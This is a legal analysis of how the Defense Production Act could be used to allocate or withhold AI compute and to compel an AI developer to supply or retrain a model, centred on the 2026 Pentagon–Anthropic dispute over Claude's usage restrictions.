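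The government had this problem with medical supplies in 2020. Russell writes that more than ten companies with priority ratings were trying to buy meltblown fabric, a scarce raw material for N95 respirators, at the same time. That spring, officials from several departments began meeting to discuss how new ratings would affect suppliers. When supply is too short for priority ratings to meet defence needs, the government can use an allocation order instead.

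## Allocating compute to one project or away from others

Section 101(a)(2) lets the president allocate resources "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Unlike a priority rating, an allocation order doesn't depend on a purchase. For example, the government could require every large cloud company to keep a tenth of its accelerators free for defense work even if no agency had yet ordered computing time.

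People who write about AI policy have imagined the government using this power to pool the country's compute in a single project, or to keep compute away from private training runs it considers dangerous. Both uses would go well beyond anything the government has done with the power so far.

### How an allocation order works

Commerce would handle chips and data centres. It set its current standards in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), after Congress required such rules in 2009. The definitions below of the three kinds of order come from *Allocation Actions* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The examples are hypothetical.

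| Type of order | What it does | Example with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place | A cloud company keeps 10 per cent of its accelerators free |
| Directive | Makes a company do something or stop doing it, such as reducing production, or diverting facilities from one purpose to another | A data centre moves machines from a commercial chatbot to a military model |
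| Allotment | Sets the most that a particular defence use can receive | A missile-defence programme can have up to 20,000 accelerators |

Commerce can use allocation orders only when priority ratings would not meet defence needs, or would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. It must first write a plan that lists the companies affected, the share of capacity it will take from them, the start and end dates, and the likely effect on civilian customers. It must also spread the burden equitably, so that no company gives up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

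Companies have less room to refuse an allocation order than a rated order. A company that can't fully comply with an allocation order must tell Commerce why and do as much as it can. The allocation rules contain no exception for a developer that uses its data centre only for its own work, so allocation orders could reach the private data centres that rated orders mostly don't reach.

Few agencies have prepared to use the power. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, only the Commerce and Defense Departments had a process for allocation, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024).

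### The test for controlling the civilian market

Section 101(b) sets a further condition for the broadest uses. According to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can't use section 101 "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that:

- the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense
- the national defense's requirements for the material "cannot otherwise be met" without disrupting its normal civilian distribution so much that it causes "appreciable hardship".

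The hardship requirement means the president has to find that meeting the government's defence needs in some other way, for example through priority ratings alone, would cause hardship. It doesn't mean that the government must avoid causing hardship itself. Suppose rated orders were about to take nearly every new accelerator for six months, leaving hospitals with none for their diagnostic software. The president could then take control of the whole market and make sure that hospitals got some. He couldn't do this if ratings would meet the military's needs without serious harm to anyone else.

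The statute requires these findings only when the president uses priorities or allocations to control general distribution in the civilian market. Both are covered because the condition applies to all "powers granted in this section". The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 overview describes the findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statutory text doesn't support that. Under that reading, the Pentagon would need a presidential finding for the materials in each of the roughly 300,000 orders it rates every year.

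Section 101(c), the neighbouring subsection on energy, also supports the narrower reading. It expressly requires findings before the president can "require priority performance" of contracts to maximise energy supplies. Congress left those words out of section 101(b). Commerce's regulations and the Transportation Department's rule (reproduced by FindLaw) also follow the narrower reading, requiring the section 101(b) findings only for an allocation that controls general distribution.

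Neither the Act nor Commerce's allocation rules define "general distribution". An order covering a tenth of one cloud company's machines probably wouldn't count, while an order covering every accelerator in the country would. Cases in between are harder to judge in the AI industry than in most others, because a few companies own so much of the compute that an order to the three or four largest could control most of the market.

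The findings requirement in section 101(b) may not cover services. Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991, but section 101(b) still mentions only "material", so the government could argue that it needs no findings to allocate rented computing time. A cloud company could answer that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and that computing time is ancillary to the chips. Trump's March 2020 order on medical supplies gives the company some support, since it treated control of materials in the civilian market as "including applicable services".

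The Roosevelt Institute's *Priorities and Allocations* (2022) goes further and calls the allocation provisions "virtually unrestricted" for capital equipment in private markets. But section 101(b) covers "any material", with no exception for capital equipment such as servers, so a president would still need the findings to control the general market for them.

The findings may not be hard to make. In the 2020 order, Trump made them in a single sentence for all "health and medical resources" needed against COVID-19, and let the health secretary add more items later. For accelerators, Commerce's rules require the commerce secretary to make written findings and send them to the president for approval. A president could plausibly find that accelerators are scarce when customers are waiting months for them. The president would also need to identify a defence programme that required them, which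 is easy for a national AI project but much harder if the government only wants someone else to stop using them.

### What the government has allocated before

The main precedent is the Controlled Materials Plan, under which the government rationed steel, copper and aluminium from July 1951, during the Korean War. Agencies estimated how much metal their programmes needed, and officials divided each quarter's supply among them. The agencies then gave allotments to their contractors, who passed some on to their suppliers. This left less metal for civilian manufacturers. Neenan and Nicastro trace the allocation power to similar programmes in the Second World War, which were meant to maximise military production from scarce materials.

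Congress narrowed the allocation power in June 1953, as the Korean War was ending. It kept allocation for defence production but generally ended control of the civilian market, except where shortages would otherwise cause the hardship that section 101(b) describes.

Baker found in 2021 that the executive branch appeared not to have used the allocation power since the Korean War, except to designate aircraft for the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines in this programme make aircraft available to the military in a crisis, and get preference for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business in return. Because the executive branch has used the power so little, nobody has tested what the words "manner", "conditions" and "extent" allow. Baker suggests the wording is so broad that presidents may hesitate to use it, and recommends that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel give its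 view before a crisis.

Baker's finding needs one correction, because the government has used allocation to restrict what companies do with their own goods. FEMA's allocation order of April 2020 stopped companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves without the agency's approval. Customs officers held shipments while FEMA decided whether to release them, keep them for American users, or buy them under a rated order. The order exempted manufacturers with continuing export agreements if they distributed at least 80 per cent of their American output at home.

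The pandemic is a weaker precedent for AI beyond that order. Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used the allocation power to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. But Baker describes Biden's work on vaccines as "soft" allocation, in which officials talked to companies and put priority ratings on contracts so that ingredients went where they were needed. Steering materials through rated contracts does not show that a president can direct a whole market.

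In all these cases, the government was dividing up something that it or the public needed. Compute is also harder to ration than metal, because unused computing time can't be stored until the next allotment, as copper can. And a large training run needs thousands of accelerators working closely together, so 100,000 in one data centre are worth more than the same number spread across fifty small ones.

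### Pooling the country's compute in one project

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes a race between a fictional American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese rival. OpenBrain gets a defence contract with a DX rating, and the government considers concentrating the country's compute in the company. At one point, OpenBrain has twice the Chinese project's compute, and the other American companies together have five times the Chinese project's. If OpenBrain received all of the other companies' compute, it would have three and a half times as much as before.

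The authors don't think this would be legally simple. In a footnote, they write that it would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the other companies' chief executives resisted, though the government might be able to buy them off. They expect the courts to be too slow or too deferential to stop the president. They may be right about what would happen, but an order can be unlawful even if no court stops it.

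*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the Act might let the government build AGI under its direct control without nationalising the companies. If the government's project took all the necessary compute, nobody else could train a frontier model. The paper calls this a possible "de-facto ban" and says a literal reading of the Act appears to allow it, although its feasibility is contested. But the paper relies on a phrase about controlling distribution "in the marketplace" that comes from section 101(c), the energy provision, where it is part of a restriction on the president. Section 101(a)(2) is the better authority for pooling compute, subject to the findings in section 101(b).

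#### How large the project could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. This would be about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, and 500 times what xAI used for Grok 3, the largest run they knew of at the time. They assumed that the government would start the project, consolidate private compute, and have ample money and political support.

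In one calculation, Berg and Ho suppose that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent going to hardware. That annual sum is about 0.8 per cent of American GDP, the same share as the Apollo programme took at its peak. They start from Nvidia's H100 accelerator, which provides 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar, and assume that later chips improve on this by 30 per cent a year.

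- Speed of all the hardware: 0.8 × 244 × 10^9 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second
- Speed in practice, if less precise arithmetic doubles it but the chips average only 40 per cent of their maximum: 1.7 × 10^22 × 2 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations a second
- Total in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds: about 1.2 × 10^29 operations

The other calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. The headline estimate lies between the two results.

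Most of this growth would come from buying more chips, which allocation can't do. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and move it forward by about a year. This implies the largest project already has between a fifth and a quarter of the available compute.

The estimate's timeline is now out of date because Berg and Ho counted three years of spending from 2025, and there is still no public sign of such a project. If the government began in January 2027, the three years would end in late 2029. Epoch AI had already judged in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, without assuming a national project, that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030. On that comparison, a project started in 2027 would lose most of the two-year acceleration in the original estimate.

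American companies are on course to produce roughly 6.9 million accelerators of Nvidia's B300 class in 2026, each more than twice as fast as an H100, although some will go abroad. So 27 million H100 equivalents no longer looks extraordinary. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that private growth will slow because larger projects take longer to complete and investors want to see returns before they spend more. A government that didn't need a commercial return could avoid the second delay, but it would still have to wait for the data centres to be built.

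Berg and Ho mention further problems themselves. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips just when the government most wanted them. Developers also need to test their methods at intermediate sizes before they risk an enormous run, and extra chips don't speed up all of those tests.

#### What the law would make difficult

A national project would have a fairly good claim to some of the country's compute. The Secretary of Defense could determine that it was a military programme, and the president could make the findings about scarcity. The government would have more trouble taking all of the compute, or taking it only from the leading company's rivals.

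Commerce's rule that the burden be shared equitably is a problem for the plan in *AI 2027*. An order that emptied the trailing companies' data centres and left OpenBrain's untouched would make some companies give up a disproportionate share of the market. Commerce could change the rule, but section 101(d) requires it to follow the ordinary procedure for federal regulations, which usually includes public comment.

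Suppose Commerce instead took half of every company's compute. If the largest developer started with 20 to 25 per cent of the national total, the pool would be 2 to 2.5 times the size of that developer's original share. At the recent growth rate of about four times a year that Berg and Ho cite, this would be worth six to eight months of progress, compared with about a year for full consolidation. The pool would also be scattered across many sites and different kinds of chips. China has this problem in Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, where mixed chips are hard to connect efficiently and many small clusters are too far apart to be useful.

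Electricity would be another difficulty. Berg and Ho estimate that a single site for their full project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They suggest that the government could use the Act to prioritise orders for new generating equipment, which fits the priority power well. They also say the Act lets the government requisition electricity from nearby plants, but Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953. Baker suggests section 101(c) for routing energy to server farms in an emergency. But that section is for maximising energy supplies, so it is a better basis for building a power station than for choosing who gets its electricity.

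As with a rated order, the project would get only the use of the machines, not its rivals' model weights or research staff. The owners might still argue that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation.

### Denying compute to private training runs

Hastings-Woodhouse treats a ban on private training as a side effect of a government project that needs the chips. A president might also want to stop a training run even if the government didn't need the chips, perhaps because officials feared the resulting model would help terrorists design a biological weapon. Commerce's rules would help, because they allow a directive to make a company stop producing something and to prohibit the use of particular materials, services or facilities.

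Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 accelerators, and a missile-defence programme urgently needs 60,000 of them. Priority ratings have failed to secure enough. Commerce could order the developer to divert the machines, even if this ended the training run. The developer could argue that Commerce should have taken more from other companies, but it would have trouble arguing that the order was not an allocation.

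Suppose Commerce orders the developer not to train the model, even though no defence programme needs the accelerators. Because the order concerns one company, it might not control the "general distribution" of accelerators, and so might not need the findings in section 101(b). But Commerce's own rules would be an obstacle, because they allow allocation orders only when supply is too small to meet defence needs, or when meeting those needs through priority ratings would badly disrupt the economy.

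The government could try to halt other projects by giving a defence project far more compute than it could use, then present the result as a shortage. Commerce would have to defend a written plan that stated its objective and how much compute it was taking. If the defence project was allotted far more than it needed, that would be good evidence that the real aim was to stop the other projects.

#### Securing resources or restricting technology

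The broader objection to a halt would apply even if Commerce changed its rules. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The president can allocate resources only to promote the national defense, which the Act defines as a list of programmes and activities.
2. Allocation promotes those programmes by getting them materials, services or facilities that they need.
3. If no defence programme needs the compute, stopping a private training run doesn't get any of them anything.
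4. Therefore, an order that only stops the run is not an allocation to promote the national defense.

The Act's stated purpose supports this argument. Its findings concern American industry's ability to supply what the national defense needs, and the other surviving titles mostly help the government finance, organise or learn about that supply. The word "allocate" also supports the argument, since it normally means giving something to someone.

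Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to create a system in which developers need government approval to train or release dangerous models. One reason is the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they read a statute to give the executive powers of vast economic or political significance. A president who used "allocate" to decide which AI models could exist would be claiming that kind of power. The National Taxpayers Union warns in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that overextending the Act through novel readings could endanger its legitimate use in real crises.

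The best reply is that allocation can also help the national defense by withholding resources. If a model would make a terrorist attack with a biological weapon much easier, keeping compute away from it would directly promote homeland security, which the Act lists as part of the national defense. The president can also allocate "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks appropriate. On this view, he could allocate accelerators to developers on condition that no training run used more than 10^26 operations, or allocate them none for frontier training.

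Supporters of this reading can also point out that restriction has always been part of the Act. A carmaker that got less copper in 1951 had to make fewer cars. Section 102 (50 U.S.C. 4512) lets the president designate materials that people may not accumulate beyond their reasonable needs. The Act's origins were also partly about restraint. An article in American Affairs traces the Act to a 1949 economic stabilisation bill and argues that Truman wanted the Act's powers to control inflation as well as to supply an army.

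These examples show that the Act can restrict people, but they offer less support for a halt when nobody else needs the compute. The government withheld copper from carmakers so that weapons factories could have it, and stopped exports of masks so that American hospitals could have them. A rule against hoarding likewise makes scarce goods available to others. The powers for controlling inflation were separate, and Congress let the most important of them, wage and price controls, lapse in 1953.

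The words "upon such conditions" have the same weakness, because they describe how the president may allocate something. They strongly support a condition on compute that the government is already allocating because of a real shortage. For example, if Commerce were dividing scarce accelerators between defence projects and private developers, it could reasonably forbid developers to use their share for the largest training runs, which would quickly use it up. A requirement that developers pass a safety test would be harder to connect to the shortage. A nationwide ban on large training runs when accelerators were plentiful would depend almost entirely on the word "conditions". It would also still need a finding under section 101(b) that the national defense had requirements for accelerators that it couldn't otherwise meet.

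Even a lawful allocation might not slow frontier AI. If the government took compute from five private training runs and gave it to a national AGI project, it would stop those five runs and make a much larger one possible. To reduce total frontier training, it would have to use the accelerators for other work, such as running existing models for the military or testing them for dangerous abilities. Commerce would need to show that that work was a defence programme and needed that much compute.

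## Forcing a developer to supply a model on new terms or retrain it

A priority rating can put the government's orders ahead of other customers', and an allocation order can give it more computing capacity, but neither changes a developer's model or the rules for using it. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its model Claude for purposes the company had ruled out. The Pentagon never issued an order, so no court has decided whether it could have. The answer depends mostly on whether Claude without its restrictions is something Anthropic already sells or a new product.

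### The dispute of February 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that a military use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that already applied to force in general, not a higher one written for AI.

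According to Rozenshtein, those terms conflicted with Anthropic's existing contract, which contained restrictions the Pentagon had originally accepted. Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policy for the military, but it insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the evening of Friday 27 February to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either invoke the Act to make the company tailor Claude to the military's needs, or cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That designation would require other military contractors to certify that they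 didn't use Claude in their work.

Accounts of the threat differ in a way that matters legally. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model "without any safeguards", which suggests retraining. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a threat to use the software even if the company didn't agree, which sounds more like using the same model on different terms.

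On 26 February, Amodei refused to drop either restriction (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The Pentagon had called the offer Anthropic rejected its "best and final" (Nolan 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*), but the company said it wasn't walking away from the talks (O'Brien 2026).

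The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell repeated the ultimatum, with a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday. He threatened to end the partnership and declare the company a supply chain risk, but didn't list the Act among the penalties. AP reported that officials appeared to be backing away from it. The government then used other means. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to Business Today (2026), and on 4 March the company received a letter designating it a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would challenge the designation in court.

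### The case for each side

Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. The case for this position rests on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, which writes the laws that bind the armed forces, but they do not elect Anthropic's managers. If every supplier added its own limits to the law, a commander's options would depend on whose product the military had bought, and a dispute over what a contract means could interrupt an operation.

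Officials thought they had already seen a sign of this. They said Anthropic had raised concerns with its partner, the software company Palantir, about the use of Claude in the US raid against the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied this, and said the two restrictions had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work. The question was more urgent because Claude was then the only model running in the Pentagon's classified systems.

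The Pentagon also said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the restrictions would have had little practical effect. But a government can object to giving a supplier a veto over a use even if it has no plans for that use.

Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the restriction on weapons by arguing that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, and that Anthropic wouldn't knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans'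 movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

Manufacturers of many products could make the argument about weapons, since they often know best where a product will fail. The Pentagon could reply that it tests its own weapons and takes responsibility for using them. The argument about surveillance is a weaker reason for a company to overrule the government, because it is Congress's job to decide whether to ban a kind of surveillance that is now lawful.

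But Anthropic didn't need to win either argument to turn down a sale. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor, and offered to help it switch. One can believe both that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI and that a company may decline to supply the military. The government threatened to use the Act to take away that choice. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should have set rules for military AI itself, in which case Anthropic would probably have been more comfortable selling to the military and the threat would never have arisen.

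### When a company must accept an order

Under section 101(a)(1), the president can require "acceptance and performance" of contracts that he considers necessary for the national defense. This power has at least three possible readings, depending on which words in the U.S. Code one emphasises.

| Reading | What a company must accept | Words that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Work under contracts it already has | The president can give priority to performance "under contracts or orders" |
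| Middle | New orders for things it already supplies | He can require acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority" |
| Broad | New orders for anything it is able to make | He can require it of "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" |

The narrow reading is hard to defend, because a company that already has a contract has nothing left to accept, and because DPAS requires suppliers to accept new rated orders. That leaves the middle and broad readings, which differ on whether the government can order a product that doesn't exist yet.

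Baker wrote in 2021 that the section could be read either way. He found that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seemed to take the broad view on their websites, and thought Obama's 2012 order suggested it too. But the order only mentions requiring "acceptance and priority performance of contracts", without specifying what the contracts are for. FEMA's current summary is no more specific. It describes a power to make businesses "prioritize and accept contracts", and Neenan and Nicastro use similar words. These descriptions fit the middle reading just as well.

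Baker's quotation of the section omits a phrase that helps companies. The full text lets the president require companies to accept and perform contracts "in preference to other contracts or orders", which suggests a power to move an order up the queue, not a general power to assign work. But the phrase doesn't rule out the broad reading, because a carmaker could accept a contract for ventilators and perform it in preference to its contracts for cars.

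Something like this happened in 2020, when General Motors, which doesn't ordinarily make ventilators, worked with a company that does. Baker says officials seem to have settled such questions case by case during the pandemic. General Motors' example shows that a company can fill a government order for a product it doesn't usually make, but not that the government can force an unwilling company to do so.

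Baker concluded that if Congress wants companies to accept orders for products they don't ordinarily supply, it should state this clearly in the law and address the liability and risk involved. He called the text ambiguous. Rozenshtein relies on Baker but goes a little further, writing that the text doesn't cover such orders.

Commerce's own rules favour the middle reading. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a supplier may reject a rated order in two situations that matter here:

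- The buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

FEMA reproduces both grounds on its website, which is hard to reconcile with the broad view that Baker found there. A supplier can use them only if it doesn't discriminate among customers, so if it gives certain terms to a bank, it couldn't refuse them to the Pentagon.

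Both grounds also apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, told AP that the government might try to overrule a company that relied on them. The Pentagon would need Commerce's help to do this. Commerce can set aside only its own rules, so it can't authorise an order for a new product if the statute doesn't.

### Faster access to the existing service

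Suppose a Pentagon agency has bought a year of location records for a million Americans and wants to use Claude to build a profile of each person. If Amodei is right about the current law, the purchase itself is legal. A rated order for the existing service would put the agency's requests ahead of other customers', but the contract would still forbid using Claude for this job.

A supplier must fill rated orders on its ordinary terms, so Anthropic could keep the restrictions it normally applies but couldn't add new ones just because an order was rated. Rozenshtein calls the government's power to get this kind of priority well established and notes that it wasn't at issue in the dispute.

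A rated order could have mattered more if Anthropic had tried to stop supplying the military. The Pentagon could then have ordered the same service on the same terms, and neither ground for rejection would have applied. But Amodei had offered to keep Claude available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the Pentagon needed it.

### The same model without the usage policy

Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon was most likely demanding the existing model without the contractual restrictions. Under those terms, the agency in the example could at least submit its surveillance job without breaking the contract.

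The government would argue that this is the same product on new terms, since the model would have the same weights and capabilities. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer anyone Claude without them.

The government has the better argument that the restrictions aren't part of the product, because the agency would be sending requests to the same model and the two services wouldn't differ technically. But Anthropic would have a ground for rejecting the order under DPAS whichever way a court classified the restrictions. If they aren't part of the product, they are part of the terms, and a supplier can reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms.

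The government could reply that "terms of sale or payment" covers only matters such as price, credit and delivery. That reading is possible, but conditions of use are a large part of what any software customer agrees to. The government could also point out that Anthropic adapts its usage policy for the military, so its terms may not be "regularly established". The company would answer that its military contracts have never allowed either disputed use.

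Commerce could also direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway. The two sides would then again be arguing over the statute, which doesn't specify who writes the terms of a compelled contract. On the government's reading, the president can require a company to perform any contract he considers necessary. A company could object that this reading would also let him dictate the price, though section 104 forbids price controls without Congress's approval and, as Baker notes, nothing in the Act requires companies to accept less than fair market value.

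The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably tilts the case towards the government, but he cites Bullock's view that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

Commerce's allocation rules are less favourable to the government than the statute is. *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars a company from responding to an allocation order with terms that differ from those it used before. The rule is meant to stop companies from discriminating against the order, but it implies that their existing terms, which could include a usage policy, will continue.

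Since allocation is for needs that priority ratings can't meet, Commerce would also have trouble explaining what was in short supply. The Pentagon already had Claude and was complaining that it couldn't use it for everything, not that it couldn't get enough of it. The government would therefore have a plausible case under the statute but a poor one under the regulations, unless Commerce changed or overrode them.

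### A retrained model

Even without the restriction in the contract, the agency might not get its profiles, because Claude's safety training could make it decline the job. Anthropic's engineers would then have to retrain it.

Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPAS ground for rejecting orders for items "not supplied" would fit it well. Commerce's rules on changing accepted orders also help the developer. An amendment that significantly alters the supplier's schedule creates a new order, which the supplier can accept or reject under the usual rules. A "minor variation in size or design" before production starts doesn't create a new order, but retraining a frontier model is unlikely to count as a minor variation.

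The government's best reply would be that Anthropic already adapts models for customers, and that it is only ordering more of this service. In his February statement, Amodei described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers. The strength of this argument would depend on what the earlier work involved. If Anthropic had adjusted a model to handle intelligence reports, for example, that would be poor evidence that it also sells models without protections against domestic surveillance.

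A defence consultant suggested to Axios that the customisation might help Anthropic instead, arguing that the government can use the Act to speed up production of commercially available goods, but Claude's military version is custom-built software. This argument is unconvincing, because the Pentagon routinely puts priority ratings on orders for missiles and warships, which are not sold to the public.

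Rozenshtein questions whether courts would treat retraining as "development", and so as a service, especially under the major questions doctrine. Even if they did, the government would need the broad reading of "acceptance and performance" unless Anthropic already performs that service. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates its right to free speech.

Such an order would be hard to enforce in any case. Each rated order needs a delivery date, but engineers may not know how long it takes to remove one behaviour without damaging others. The order would bind the company but not its employees, who could resign. Hegseth also wanted the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, so Anthropic would have to repeat the work for each new version. Prosecutors can charge a company that wilfully refuses a valid order, but they would struggle to prove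 that it had retrained a model badly on purpose.

#### The comparison with Apple

In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple's engineers write custom software to unlock iPhones by defeating a protection the company had built into them. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which courts use to fill gaps in their other powers. In one of the cases, Rozenshtein recounts, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request, reasoning that Congress had decided against giving the government that power.

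Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote it expressly to compel companies. That difference matters, but it doesn't settle whether the power extends to a product a company has never made. If the text is ambiguous, a judge could reason, as the New York judge did, that Congress hadn't granted the specific power at issue.

The comparison with Apple fits a demand for retraining much better than a demand to drop the usage policy. Anthropic could delete a contract term without writing any software, while the Apple dispute was about making the company's engineers build software. Baker suggested in 2021 that the Apple litigation could serve as a model and a deterrent for disputes over AI under the Act. He wanted to test the law's limits before a crisis, because governments are more likely to overreach during one.

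### What the exemption for chemical and biological weapons implies

The Pentagon had clashed with suppliers over the use of their products before. In 1990 it needed thionyl chloride, a common industrial chemical, to make nerve gas. The only two American producers, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, refused to sell it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Balk at Selling Nerve Gas Element to U.S* (1990). Both said company policy forbade sales that would contribute to the spread of chemical weapons, and a Mobay spokesman told Time that such work was unethical. The Army wanted 160,000 pounds, less than 1 per cent of what Mobay could make in a year, so capacity wasn't the problem.

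Officials said they could compel the sale under the Act, and the White House considered doing so. That June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons within ten years, as GAO noted in 1991.

The 1990 case is closer to the demand for Claude without a usage policy than the ventilator contracts are, because the chemical companies already made the product and objected only to how this buyer would use it. The case shows that officials in an earlier administration also thought the Act could override a supplier's ethical policy, but it doesn't show that a court would have agreed.

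Two years later, Congress added section 104(b), which bars the government from using Title I to make a private person "assist in any way" with chemical or biological warfare capabilities (U.S. Code, *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* and the sections that follow). The president can lift this ban or delegate that decision to a cabinet-level official, who can't delegate it further. Obama's 2012 order gave the power to the Secretary of Defense. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Congress was responding to the dispute over nerve gas.

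Section 104(b) helps the government in one respect, because courts often infer from a single express exception that Congress didn't intend others. A company that objects to autonomous weapons has no similar clause, so its ethical objection alone wouldn't excuse it from an otherwise valid order. Congress would also have had little reason to write the exemption if Title I could never force unwilling companies to help make weapons.

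But the exemption doesn't show how far Title I reaches, because it would make sense even if the government could only demand chemicals that companies already sold. It therefore gives the government some support for demanding an existing model for weapons work, but almost none for demanding a retrained one. The exemption mainly makes a senior official take responsibility for the decision, rather than giving companies an absolute right to refuse. Congress could require the same for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

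Section 104(b) might apply to part of what the Pentagon threatened in 2026. Developers commonly train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons. If the Pentagon ordered a version of Claude "without any safeguards", Anthropic would have to remove that training too, and could argue that doing so would assist biological warfare capabilities. The government might answer that it wanted the model for defensive research, but the clause also covers "other involvement" in such capabilities, a very broad phrase. This would be only a small obstacle for Hegseth, since he can authorise the work himself.

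### How a threat works without a court ruling

A threat to use the Act can succeed even if a court would strike down the order, because the company has to respond before it knows how a court would rule. If it refuses and the order turns out to be valid, it may have committed a crime. Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A judge would probably have time to act before engineers finished retraining a model. But if the order only removed contract terms, the military could start using the model in new ways at once.

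Until the government issues an order, a company has little to challenge in court, and the government doesn't risk a defeat that would weaken the Act in later disputes. Baker observed that just having a power sometimes gives the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein similarly argued that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour. An official took a similar view in 1990, telling the Los Angeles Times that invoking the Act would send the chemical companies a message to reconsider their policies.

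Competition added to the pressure on Anthropic by making it easier to replace. Rozenshtein wrote that by 25 February other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. They may have done so for commercial reasons unrelated to the Act, so their agreement isn't good evidence that the threat of using it works.

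The threat didn't work on Anthropic, which had reasons to doubt that the Pentagon would carry it out. A defence official had told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because it needed Claude immediately. An order under the Act would have left the military relying on an unwilling supplier, probably during a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned of a massive legal fight that could undermine the Pentagon's efforts to adopt AI.

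The Pentagon's two threats also weakened each other, although they weren't strictly contradictory. Officials could reasonably worry about a supplier they needed but couldn't fully control. But that worry is a reason to find a replacement, which the government chose to do when it gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

Dodge, the Vanderbilt lawyer, worried that if Anthropic gave in, other officials might use similar threats to control private companies. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the Act if he used it as a weapon against American companies. Representative Sam Liccardo, also a Democrat, planned an amendment to the Act in response to the dispute, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon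 AI fight* (2026). Losing bipartisan support could damage this law more than most, because Congress has to keep renewing it.

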